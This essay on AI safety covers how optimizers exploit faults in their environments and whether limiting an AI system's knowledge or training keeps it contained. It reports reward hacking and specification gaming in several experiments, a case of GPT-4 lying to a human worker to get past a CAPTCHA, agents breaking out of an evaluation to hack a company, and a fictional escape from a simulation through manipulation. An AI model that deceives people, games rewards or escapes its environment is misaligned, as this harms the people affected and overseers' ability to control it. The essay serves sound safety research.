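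Cutting a metal rod to a length of √2 meters is a different problem from calculating √2 to the same accuracy. The target number is the same, but the domain of the cutting task includes a workshop, where heat, vibration and worn tools all change the rod's length. A system that cuts the rod could therefore improve its score by controlling any of them.

Even a computer's arithmetic can differ from the mathematics it implements. Suppose a program searches for a positive number that can be added to 1 without changing it. No such number exists in mathematics, but 10⁻²⁰ works in the standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that most computers use, because the computer keeps only about 16 significant digits and rounds the sum back to 1. The search has found a fault in its environment, though the only consequence is a wrong answer.

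### How optimizers exploit the test

An optimizer can exploit whatever its candidates face in testing. If it tests them in a simulator, it can use the simulator's errors and simplifications. If it tests them on a physical device, it can use any physical process that affects the device. The designer may think of these as background conditions, but they contribute to the score:

test score = intended score + effect of anything unintended in the test.

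A fault in a test can be too rare to matter in ordinary use and still determine the result of a search. Suppose a million possible designs have intended scores between 0 and 100, and ten of them trigger a fault that adds 1,000 points. An engineer who tries 100 designs at random has about a 0.1% chance of seeing the fault, and will probably conclude that the test is sound. A search that tries all million designs will always choose one of the ten.

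The optimizer can exploit the fault without recognizing it as one, because selection by score favors a design that triggers the fault just as it would favor a good design. Two experiments with electronic circuits show how much an optimizer can exploit without any knowledge of electronics.

### Thompson's tone discriminator

In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) used artificial evolution to design a circuit on a real chip, a field-programmable gate array. This type of chip is a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can change. Thompson used 100 cells in one corner, with one input and one output. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, ideally by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

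An engineer would normally use a clock or external timing components for this task, but Thompson provided neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the input lasts about 100,000 times as long. Many people thought the cells alone couldn't measure such long intervals.

A string of 1,800 bits specified each design, which allows more than 10⁵⁴¹ designs. The search began with 50 random strings. A desktop computer loaded each one onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and measured the output voltage. Apart from scaling and calibration, the score was

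|average output during 1 kHz − average output during 10 kHz|.

The program copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred 49 others, with higher-ranked strings more likely to become parents. It sometimes combined two parents' strings, and it changed an average of 2.7 bits in each new string.

The best of the original 50 designs gave a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best design mostly copied the input to the output. By generation 3,500 the output looked right when displayed on an oscilloscope, but some unwanted spikes remained until around generation 4,100. The experiment took two to three weeks, mainly because each test lasted five seconds.

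Thompson then fixed the outputs of the final circuit's cells one at a time, checked whether performance fell, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no wired path by which they could influence the output, yet fixing them made the circuit worse, in one case much worse. Thompson suggested that they might affect their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

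On a circuit diagram, these unconnected cells would look useless. The diagram is a simplified model that lets people design chips without calculating how every piece of metal and silicon interacts. Evolution tested its candidates on the chip itself, so the simplification didn't limit it. The program's actions were still restricted, since it could only set 1,800 bits and no setting could damage the chip.

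The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During evolution the chip's temperature stayed within about 5°C of 31.2°C, and the circuit worked perfectly throughout that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C with a light bulb or cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows, the output became unsteady for one of the tones.

Thompson also loaded the final population onto a different part of the same chip. The previously best design lost about 7% of its score, but another design came within 0.1% of a perfect score. After 100 more generations, performance was perfect again.

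The evolved circuit did what Thompson wanted, so it is not a case of reward hacking. Its unusual use of physics probably saved space, and Thompson argued that a human designer would need significantly more silicon for the same task. But a good score in one laboratory doesn't guarantee a good score elsewhere. Thompson imagined using such a circuit to decode data sent over a telephone line, and in that use a cold room could cause errors.

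Thompson proposed testing each design on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. A design that relied on one chip's peculiarities would then get a lower score. But evolution could still use anything that all the chips had in common, whether or not the designer knew about it.

### An oscillator that became a radio

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes a search in which the outside influence did defeat the purpose. Layzell was trying to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Oscillators usually get their timing from a capacitor, which stores and releases charge, but Layzell's circuits had only ten transistors, connected by a board of programmable switches.

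In early trials, which rewarded only the frequency and strength of an oscillation, random circuits almost never oscillated, so the search had nothing to build on. Layzell therefore also rewarded the strength of any output, even noise. For a signal above 60 Hz, the score was

a + k × (f_min/f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the average strength of the signal, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. A steady signal at 20 kHz would get 80% of the available frequency points. At 60 Hz or below, the circuit got only a. Layzell chose this cutoff to avoid rewarding circuits that picked up the 50 Hz hum of the British electricity supply.

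Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored high, but an oscilloscope showed weak signals with rapidly changing frequencies. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby laboratory computers. The tracks on the circuit board served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high resistance that a receiver needs.

The score and the environment both contributed to this result. The score rewarded amplified noise and used 20 measurements over two milliseconds, or only 50 cycles at the target frequency. Some radio signals stayed steady long enough to earn frequency points as well. In a room shielded from radio waves, the same score would still have rewarded noise, but the circuits would have had no computer signals to amplify. Layzell had anticipated interference from the mains and excluded it, but this did not exclude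 interference at other frequencies.

Other circuits used other parts of the room. In earlier experiments, some worked only while the oscilloscope meant to observe them was plugged in, because they used it as an electrical path to zero volts. Some oscillators stopped when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench, even though the laboratory had good power supplies and extensive filtering.

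Unplugging equipment is a useful test for such influences, but it covers only the equipment somebody thinks to unplug. The researchers still could not fully explain how the successful oscillators worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the circuit didn't oscillate.

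### Does a simulator close the environment?

If the same search had run in a simulator, the circuits could not have received radio waves unless somebody had programmed radio waves into it. Bird and Layzell criticize simulators on these grounds, arguing that a programmer has to specify in advance how a simulated device and its surroundings can interact, so a simulation can't produce a sensor for something the programmer left out.

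This is right about influences from outside the program. But programmers can specify an interaction without knowing it, because a program also contains the consequences of its mistakes. Even if the laboratory can't affect a simulation, the simulator can still contain many interactions that its programmers don't know about and an optimizer could discover.

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, found an example in Q*bert, an Atari video game in which a character hops between platforms. They used a simple evolutionary method from the 1970s to train neural networks to play eight Atari games. A network received a small grayscale version of the last few screens and output a joystick movement. It began with random settings and no information about the game, and the search evaluated it only by the points it scored.

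Each network had about 1.7 million adjustable numbers. In every round, the program made 798 copies of the current network, added different random changes to each and let each copy play a game. It then combined the changes from the 50 best copies, giving more weight to the better ones, and used the result as the next network. Each training run used 400 processors for ten hours.

One of the networks learned to exploit the ordinary rules of Q*bert. When an enemy was next to its character, the network made the character jump off the platforms, and the enemy followed. The character lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for another life, so the network repeated this indefinitely instead of finishing the level.

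Another solution used a fault in the game. The network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. For reasons Chrabaszcz and colleagues could not explain, the game then made the platforms blink and awarded close to a million points within the time limit, instead of moving on to the next level.

The trick was unreliable. When they played 30 games with the same network and slightly different starts, 22 ended with low scores. Their three Q*bert runs averaged about 263,000, 16,700 and 5,100 points. The highest average is consistent with a few games near a million points and many low scores.

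In Q*bert, the search had a single score, a short list of actions and no prior knowledge, but it still found a trick that the designers didn't know about. Every effect of the trick stayed inside the game. A joystick movement could change the platforms and the score, but it could not send a message or spend money. This holds as long as the software running the game has no fault that lets joystick movements affect the rest of the computer.

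### Flawed rewards and loose environments

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who built or studied them. It divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories. In the first, the reward is flawed, and the system earns it by valid means that don't serve the intended purpose. In the second, the reward may be reasonable, but glitches or missing constraints in the environment let the system bypass the challenge.

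The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of simulated battles based on the computer game StarCraft II, rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some enemy shields recover over time, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of winning the battle. The flaw was in the reward, because the agents were playing by the game's normal rules.

In early experiments with a simpler reward, the agents learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, which was fairly competent, then took over and fought for them. Their results improved steadily, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. The reward for winning was reasonable, but the environment allowed the agents to hand the task to another program.

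The researchers fixed this by changing the boundary so that the built-in AI no longer intervened. Dharna and colleagues point out that if the researchers had instead penalized agents for leaving the area, the same behavior would have counted as a flaw in the reward. How the behavior is classified therefore depends partly on the fix, although only the new boundary made the strategy unavailable.

Baker and colleagues (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. The first playing area had no edges, so the hiders took hold of a movable wall and ran away behind it endlessly. The researchers then added outer walls and a penalty for going too far beyond the playing area.

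The agents then learned to build shelters and climb over walls with ramps, as the researchers had hoped, but they also found faults in the physics. Agents could push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so the seekers climbed onto boxes and rode them to the hiders' shelters. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by pushing them into a corner at the right angle, which forced them through the outer wall and out of the seekers' reach. The designers had added walls and thought of the playing area as closed, but the simulator still let objects pass through the walls.

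A simulator can also be a neural network that has learned to imitate an environment. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built one for the video game Doom and trained a small control program inside it. In some games, the program moved in ways that kept the simulated monsters from ever firing. When a fireball did begin to form, the program could move in a way that made it disappear.

This trick doesn't work in the real game. The control program also had access to the imitation's internal state, which a human player of Doom never sees, and this made the faults easier to exploit. A learned simulator is also harder to check, because its rules are spread across the network's parameters instead of written in readable code.

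Dharna and colleagues conclude that a system will reach outside its intended environment if doing so achieves its goal. Their examples show that this can happen with several kinds of optimizer, but not how often, because they chose the examples for being surprising. In Layzell's experiment, half the runs produced real oscillators even though the radio signals were available.

### Limiting surprise and limiting effects

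The examples suggest two different aims for a designer. One is to ensure that people can foresee everything the system might do. The other is to limit what the system can change, even if it uses a strategy nobody foresaw.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable in a domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. A strong chess program is uncontainable on the board for a novice, who can't imagine everything it might play. It is still cognitively containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

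Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that a system less competent than people overall could still be unpredictable in a rich domain if it searched a part of the domain that people handle badly. Thompson's search fits this description, since it used no knowledge of electronics and produced a circuit that an expert couldn't fully explain.

Limiting surprise also rules out useful results, because people often run a search to find something they couldn't have thought of. A rule that allowed only foreseeable strategies would have excluded Thompson's circuit and much of AlphaZero's chess. Limiting the output's effects allows these discoveries, but it requires reliable knowledge of everything the output can affect. Even a formal guarantee covers only what its model of the environment includes.

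Designers often forget that people are part of the environment. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2023 safety evaluation in which researchers gave the language model GPT-4 a budget and access to a website for hiring workers. When a website blocked GPT-4 with a puzzle meant to exclude bots, the model had a hired worker solve it. The worker asked whether it was a robot, and GPT-4 answered that it had a vision impairment.

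The researchers had suggested hiring someone and carried out the model's actions for it, so the case is weak evidence that GPT-4 could have done this alone, although GPT-4 generated the lie itself. The connection to one worker also extended the model's environment to a website that was supposed to keep bots out.

In 2026, agents in supposedly isolated evaluations affected real organizations. In one incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, which evaluates AI systems, and OpenAI's technical report examine this incident.

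Detecting an agent's effects outside the task environment takes different methods from detecting outside influences on the task. Thompson could detect the influence of temperature by changing it and watching the score. But an agent may affect a computer outside the task without any change in its score, so somebody has to monitor the connections to the outside or remove them before the search begins.

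## Does limited knowledge limit what an optimizer can find?

Limited knowledge keeps an optimizer from finding a strategy only if the optimizer can neither work out the missing facts nor discover them by acting. A planning program that searches only its own model of the world can't choose an action for effects that the model leaves out. A program that searches by trial and error can find the same action by accident, so limited knowledge usually slows it instead of stopping it.

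### Supplied, inferred and gathered knowledge

Designers supply some of a system's knowledge before it starts work, as training data or written rules. The system can infer more from what it has, as someone who knows a room's length and width can calculate its floor area. It can also learn by acting and observing the result. Leaving a fact out of the training data therefore doesn't by itself prevent the system from inferring or discovering it.

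Suppose a robot earns points for carrying boxes out of a room with ten buttons on the wall, one of which opens a hatch that makes the trip much shorter. If the robot is a planner and the buttons do nothing in its model, it will never plan to press one. Every plan that includes a press looks slightly worse than the same plan without it, and more computing time doesn't change that. A robot that learns by trial and error will sometimes press buttons at random. If it never repeats a button, it will find the right one in 5.5 presses on average, without knowing what a hatch is. The searches that produced Thompson's and Layzell's circuits also worked by trial and error.

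Now suppose the hatch opens only after ten presses in the right order, with ten buttons to choose from each time. There are ten billion possible sequences, and trying them all at one per second would take about 317 years. A planner that knows the code needs one attempt. If a light confirms each correct press and a wrong press does nothing but use up time, trial and error needs at most 100 presses.

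Ignorance therefore limits trial and error most when success takes a long sequence of actions and the score doesn't reward partial progress. The consequences of failure also matter. A program can crash a simulated car a million times, but one that learned to rob banks by trial and error would probably attract attention after a few failures. Many systems combine planning with learning from experience, and one accidental press may be enough to correct such a system's model.

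### AlphaZero and the use of a simulator

AlphaZero could learn without human games because the rules of chess gave it a perfect simulator. Silver and colleagues also supplied a way to represent the board and the moves, and a few settings, such as the typical number of legal moves, but they didn't tell it that a queen is worth more than a pawn.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and estimates both the likely result of the game and the probability that each move is the right one. A search program then uses the rules to explore possible continuations, focusing mostly on moves that the network rates highly. After 800 of these explorations, the search usually gives a better choice of move than the network's first estimate. AlphaZero plays against itself in this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices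 and its predicted result comes closer to the actual one. The improved network makes the next search better, and the process repeats. The chess version played about 44 million games in nine hours.

AlphaZero found strong chess strategies without learning from human games, because the rules of chess determine which moves win. Playing a game inside an exact simulator amounts to calculating what the rules imply, so acting and inferring are almost the same here. But no amount of self-play could have taught AlphaZero the name of the world champion, because nothing in the simulator depends on it.

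Few practical tasks have a simulator this good, so supplied knowledge matters much more in most of them. Someone designing a drug, for example, can't test 44 million versions on patients, and a simulated patient is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it.

### Facts that a system can't work out

In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) bases a safety proposal on facts like the champion's name. He assumes that AI systems can quickly improve other AI systems, that nobody can read their contents, and that nobody yet knows how to control powerful agents. He proposes having such a system build the smallest program that can still learn well from suitable lessons. MDL stands for minimum description length, roughly the length of the shortest complete specification of the program. The smallest learner would leave out vocabulary, for instance, because it takes up a lot of space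 and is easy to teach later.

People would then control everything the learner is taught, which Drexler calls knowledge metering. They could train separate copies as specialists, such as a theorem prover or a designer of hypersonic aircraft, without teaching them language, politics or geophysics. A larger system could combine several specialists. In his sketch of an engineering system, one part talks with the user and translates the request into a formal physical description, and the parts that design and test products never deal with the user directly.

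The proposal depends on some facts being historical accidents. Drexler points out that a system that knows nothing of a language can't guess its dictionary, since it would have no reason to produce Chinese rather than English or Klingon. He says much the same of most of biology and of the parts of chemistry that depend on measured quantities such as the mass of the electron. Mathematics and logic are different because a good general learner would already have to contain much of them, at least implicitly.

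Drexler's 2019 report claims that information absent from a system's inputs, during both training and use, will be absent from its outputs, which makes tasks that require the information impossible. He allows that inference blurs the boundary, but only within limits. His example is a Wikipedia article, which "cannot be inferred from language-free knowledge of physics".

A small calculation supports him. Suppose a language has 1,000 words for everyday things, and each word could equally well have been any of 1,024 combinations of sounds. Choosing one of 1,024 options takes 10 bits of information, so the vocabulary contains 10,000 bits. The laws of physics fit every possible vocabulary equally well, so they supply none of those bits. A system that knew all of physics and guessed every word would get about one of the 1,000 right.

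### *That Alien Message*

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Yudkowsky, is the best-known argument that clever systems can infer far more than people expect. In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern, one star per second. After a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits. They notice that the pattern nearly repeats every 16,384 bits and conclude that it is a picture made of rows. Ten years later a second picture arrives, and then others.

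Researchers test theories by showing only the first 32 rows of a picture to people who haven't seen it, then checking how well those people's theories predict the other 224 rows. The researchers eventually work out the physics of the senders' universe, which has five spatial dimensions. The senders turn out to be slow and rather stupid aliens who are running our universe as a simulation, and humanity escapes from it.

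Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that there are theoretical limits. On average, one bit can't rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, and it conveys nothing about a quantity it isn't correlated with. But he thinks people wrongly assume that these limits are close to what a human could manage.

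Limited data only loosely limits what a system can infer about physics. Twenty well-chosen bits are enough to pick one theory out of a million equally likely ones, and one of the alien pictures has over four million, although many are redundant. The laws of physics also affect almost everything anyone can observe, so nearly any data contains some evidence about them. It would therefore be risky to assume that a very capable system could be kept ignorant of basic physics.

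The webcam claim is weaker than it may sound, because a system can think of a theory without being able to confirm it. Near the Earth's surface, Newton's theory and Einstein's predict almost exactly the same path for an apple, and a webcam couldn't detect the difference. A system could list both theories as candidates, but it would have to choose between them by simplicity or by making other observations.

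Yudkowsky's characters also have a great deal of time, with half a billion years passing on Earth while three days pass for the aliens. His theoretical ideal is Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives more weight to simpler ones, and would take infinite computing power. A real system with only a few hours to run could fail to reach a conclusion even if its data contained enough evidence for it.

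The escape depends mostly on knowledge that people don't infer from the pictures. The aliens try to teach them a word for "rock" and later tell them how to reply. People then learn about alien psychology through conversation, persuade the aliens to give them internet access, read alien physics papers and trick somebody into mixing vials of chemicals. Without a way to ask questions and act, humanity would have known the physics but not the aliens' network protocols.

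So the story doesn't contradict Drexler's example. Language-free physics has no correlation with the wording of an encyclopedia, and Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can learn anything from zero correlation. It is harder to tell which facts a system's actual inputs are correlated with. A list of request times, for instance, may reveal when the users sleep and therefore roughly where they live. Drexler wrote in 2015 that for informal knowledge about the world the extent of inference may be "extraordinarily hard to judge".

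His partial answer is to restart the system from the same saved state for every task. If each task reveals 100 bits about the users, a system that remembers everything will have up to 100,000 bits after 1,000 tasks, while one that restarts never has more than 100. This works only if the system can't leave notes for later copies. Drexler would let his engineering system keep a catalog of successful designs, which is a kind of memory, but the catalog's compact standard form limits how much else it could hold.

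### Broad knowledge with a bounded task

Drexler gives the example of a translation system that has broad knowledge but keeps to a bounded task. He treats the system as a function from one string of text to another. More knowledge of history or molecular biology changes which string it produces, but the output is still text.

Drexler thinks dividing knowledge into sealed compartments would often make systems worse. A module that translates chemistry textbooks benefits from what another module has learned about mathematics, and one that translates histories of chemistry benefits from knowledge of both chemistry and history. He expects developers to divide expertise in whatever way improves performance, and he thinks the resulting boundaries would be soft and of little use for safety.

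The translation example is compatible with Drexler's claim about absent information. A missing fact can prevent a system from doing a task, but having the fact doesn't make the system do anything else. In his view, the translation system is safe because it is trained and optimized for that one task. He says that knowledge that is harmless in a system for driving cars or planning urban transport could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximize profit without constraints.

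Describing translation as turning text into text leaves out the effects the translated text can have on its readers. A translator of diplomatic letters could start a quarrel by choosing a ruder word, and a system with detailed knowledge of the two governments would be able to pick that word. A system without this knowledge might choose the same word, but only by chance. Limiting knowledge would therefore add some protection, but it would also make the translations worse, while an objective that rewards only accuracy gives the system no reason to start the quarrel.

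### Removing knowledge from training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep knowledge out of a language model. They trained models from scratch on text from which they had removed material related to biological threats. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. To avoid working with dangerous facts, they measured the models' knowledge of related but fairly harmless biology.

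The filter started with a list of technical terms that a language model had compiled from scientific papers on the subject. The strictest version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A looser version passed these documents to a second program and kept the ones it classified as harmless. Even the version that needed the most computation added less than 1% to the computation used for training. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

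| Test | Unfiltered model | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related biology, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests. The filtered model scored no better than that when it rated each possible answer separately, but did better when it could compare the options. Clues in the wording may explain some of this difference. On the original version of the test, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues removed every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, but a model might still find subtler clues. A test meant to show that a model lacks certain knowledge therefore has to rule out inferring the answers as well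 as remembering them.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models, which means training them further on selected text. After about 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models were still substantially resistant to relearning it. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't raise the filtered models' scores. This would be expected if circuit breaking only blocks access to facts the model still has, while filtering prevents it from learning them.

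In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more. They think an attacker may find it harder to collect good training text, since the datasets and tests they relied on cost more than $200,000 to make.

Filtering limited the models much less once they could read the missing information. *Deep Ignorance* tested them on 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, both with and without giving them the abstract. The filtered models did well with the abstract because they could still read and reason about facts they had never learned. A model with a search tool could therefore find what it lacked with a single query. The paper adds that a person with the same tool could look up the information directly, so the model may not give much extra help. Circuit breaking made the models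 worse at using the abstracts, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

Teaching the models false biology didn't work either. O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite the papers with errors and added the altered versions to the training data, but this often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit clues in the tests.

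They also suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. When other researchers filtered toxic and harmful material from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. The distinction matters because strategies such as editing a test file or misleading a user take only ordinary knowledge of computers and people, which no developer could remove without making the model useless for most work.

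The evidence is limited because the models were small and not especially capable even for their size, and the tests measured answers to questions rather than the ability to carry out a plan. A stronger attack might also have recovered more.

### Inferring what the filter removed

A filter can also miss indirect evidence. *Connecting the Dots* (2024), by Treutlein and colleagues, tested whether language models could combine hints from many training documents. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between an unnamed city and various known cities. The model could then say that the city was Paris and answer questions about it, without reasoning in writing or seeing the distances again. Other models trained only on the results of coin tosses could say whether the coin was biased, and models trained only on pairs of numbers could describe the function that connected them.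 The results were unreliable, especially with smaller models and more complicated patterns, and the models tested are now old.

The Paris result fits the earlier distinction between regularities and historical accidents. Distances from a few known places determine a point on the globe, so the hints contained enough information to identify the city. But the model had already learned where Paris was and what it was called. If it had never encountered the name, it could have inferred from the distances that a city existed at that point, but not the city's name.

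Hints can also survive because filters usually keep or remove whole documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that could produce basic French even though its training data had seemed to contain none. The model probably learned it from stray French phrases in English pages. Removing every such page would also remove a lot of useful English, which is a reason to filter individual tokens instead. The paper also reports that removing a capability is extremely hard once a model has it.

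Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further than filtering by suppressing medical knowledge throughout training. They alternated ordinary training on filtered data, which makes a model better at predicting text, with steps that made it worse at predicting medical text. Restoring a one-billion-parameter model's ability to predict medical papers to the level of an unfiltered model then took more than 20 times as much medical text as it did after filtering alone. The suppression also weakened some of what the model was supposed to keep, although the trade-off was better in larger models.

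Results are less encouraging for AI models that work with biological data instead of ordinary language. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that filtered knowledge was sometimes easy to restore and in other cases had never disappeared. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that even where filtering works, a model may get the same capability from outside tools such as online search. Developers who want to keep a system ignorant therefore have to control both what it learns during training and what it can read afterward.

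### Removing knowledge of people or removing goals

Two proposals for safer AI take opposite approaches to knowledge. Evan Hubinger describes the first, called STEM AI, in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020). Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. The system might become very good at technical work without learning how people think, which would make it much less able to deceive or manipulate them.

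*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have broad knowledge of the world, including people, but no goals of its own. One part would develop theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would treat a statement in its training data as evidence that somebody said or wrote it, not automatically as true. Besides helping with research, it could act as a guardrail by estimating the probability that another AI system's proposed action would cause harm, so that people could block the action if the probability was too high.

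Suppose each system could score higher by persuading its operator to make a test easier. STEM AI might have an incentive to do this, but it is meant to know too little about operators to succeed. Scientist AI would have the knowledge to persuade people, but it is meant to have no goal that persuasion would serve.

STEM AI would therefore depend on people controlling its information well. Scientific papers contain names, funding statements and remarks addressed to readers, and even a cleaned set of problems reflects what people find useful or interesting. Designers could avoid some of this by using bare equations and simulated experiments, but a system trained only on those would have trouble with questions in ordinary language. The restriction also rules out much valuable work. A system that knows nothing about people could design a bridge to a formal specification, but it couldn't tell whether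 pedestrians would feel safe on it, nor could it act as a guardrail for an assistant that talks to customers, because it wouldn't recognize manipulation.

Scientist AI avoids these losses but would depend on training that produces a system without goals. Inspecting its knowledge wouldn't show whether training had succeeded, because a system that only predicts fraud and one that intends to commit it both need to understand how fraud works. People could also add a goal from outside. If another program asked Scientist AI which of 1,000 possible actions was most likely to increase a company's profits, took that action and then asked again, the combined system would pursue profit using all of Scientist AI's knowledge.

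## Does training on a narrow task produce a narrow system?

Training on a narrow task often produces a system that isn't narrow. A simple objective can lead to broad abilities if the training data or environment is varied, and training on a few thousand examples of one kind of task can change how a language model behaves on unrelated tasks. A system's training objective is therefore distinct from its abilities (what it can do) and its tendencies (what it usually does).

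A language model may be able to write a fraudulent email and still refuse nearly every request for one. Training shapes both the ability and the refusal, but the training objective need not resemble either. *Desired behaviors*, an article on ethics in machine learning, quotes Ouyang and colleagues as saying that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

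### Predicting the next word

Most of a language model's training consists of guessing how a text continues. The model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and its loss, the number that training tries to lower, is

−log₂ q,

where q is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of ½ costs one bit and a probability of ⅛ costs three. Nothing else about the text counts, so this objective is about as narrow as winning at chess.

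Suppose a web page contains "17 × 24 =", and the answer is a single token. A model that can predict only that the answer has three digits spreads its probability evenly over 900 candidates, and its loss is 9.8 bits. If it can also predict that the last digit is 8, 90 candidates remain and the loss falls to 6.5 bits. A model that can multiply has almost no loss. Arithmetic doesn't need a separate reward, because learning it lowers the model's loss. Similarly, predicting the next move in a chess game record requires some knowledge of chess, and predicting the diagnosis at the end of a case report requires some knowledge of medicine.

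The general reason is a standard identity. If p stands for the true probabilities of the next token and q for the model's, then

average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q).

H(p) is the randomness in the text itself, which no model can remove. D(p‖q) measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. To reach the lowest possible loss, a model must therefore predict the text as well as somebody who knew exactly how it came about, including people's knowledge, their moods and the events they describe.

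A particular model may learn only part of this. If one token in a million is the answer to a multiplication, learning to multiply lowers the average loss by only about 0.00001 bits per token, and a small model lowers its loss more by learning common phrases. A memorized answer gets the same score as a calculated one, so a low loss on familiar text doesn't prove that the model can calculate.

A language model's broad abilities come from the text it is trained on. The same objective applied to a file of chess moves would produce a program that predicts chess moves. This is why filtering the training data can remove an ability without changing the objective.

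### Is one reward enough?

In *Reward is enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the much more general proposal that all the abilities that make up intelligence serve the single purpose of getting an agent as much reward as possible from its environment. A squirrel whose only reward is survival does better if it can recognize nuts, remember where it buried them and predict what other squirrels will do. On this view, perception, memory and social intelligence don't need rewards of their own if the environment is rich enough to make them useful.

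Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, agree that a single reward could produce learning and imitation, and that it is enough for agents to develop and use a language. But they object to the reward being a scalar, or single number, because most decisions outside games involve several conflicting aims. Silver and his coauthors had anticipated this objection, arguing that a single number can represent a weighted combination of aims, but a weighted sum can't favor every sensible compromise.

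For example, a delivery robot may have three plans. The first scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the second scores 0 for speed and 10 for safety, and the third scores 4 for each. With any weights that add up to 1, the third plan's weighted score is 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more, so no weighting selects the third plan, though many owners would prefer it. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would select it and still produce a single number. Vamplew and colleagues describe a harder case, in which one aim comes strictly first and the second is used only to break ties. In general, no single number can represent such preferences.

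They also argue that an agent that observes its rewards separately can adapt faster when priorities change, because it has already learned about each reward. They think that using a scalar reward would make harmful outcomes much more likely, even if it could produce general intelligence.

The biological evidence from Vamplew and colleagues bears most directly on narrow training. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but the animals it produces have many separate drives, such as hunger, thirst, pain and the desire for company, and need not represent reproduction as a goal at all. The researchers use this to argue that intelligent agents need several rewards. The same evidence also shows that an optimizer with a single criterion can produce a system with many goals, none of which is the criterion itself. This lends some support to the claim they are criticizing.

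### Hide-and-seek

The hide-and-seek experiment, mentioned earlier for the faults in its physics, is an early demonstration of how much one unchanging reward can produce. In Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues' *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), one to three hiders played against one to three seekers among movable boxes, ramps and fixed walls. At each step the hiders received 1 if the seekers could see none of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The only other reward term was a penalty of 10 for leaving the playing area. For the first 40% of each game, the seekers couldn't move and nobody scored.

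An agent could move, turn, grab the nearest object or lock it in place. It received no reward for touching objects. At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million games, the hiders were pushing boxes together and locking them to make shelters. The seekers took another 75 million games to learn to climb in using ramps, but the hiders took only 10 million more to start dragging the ramps to the edge of the area and locking them there.

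The researchers expected the sequence to end there, but by 380 million games the seekers had found the box-riding trick described earlier, using the locked ramps to climb up. The hiders responded by locking every box before they built anything.

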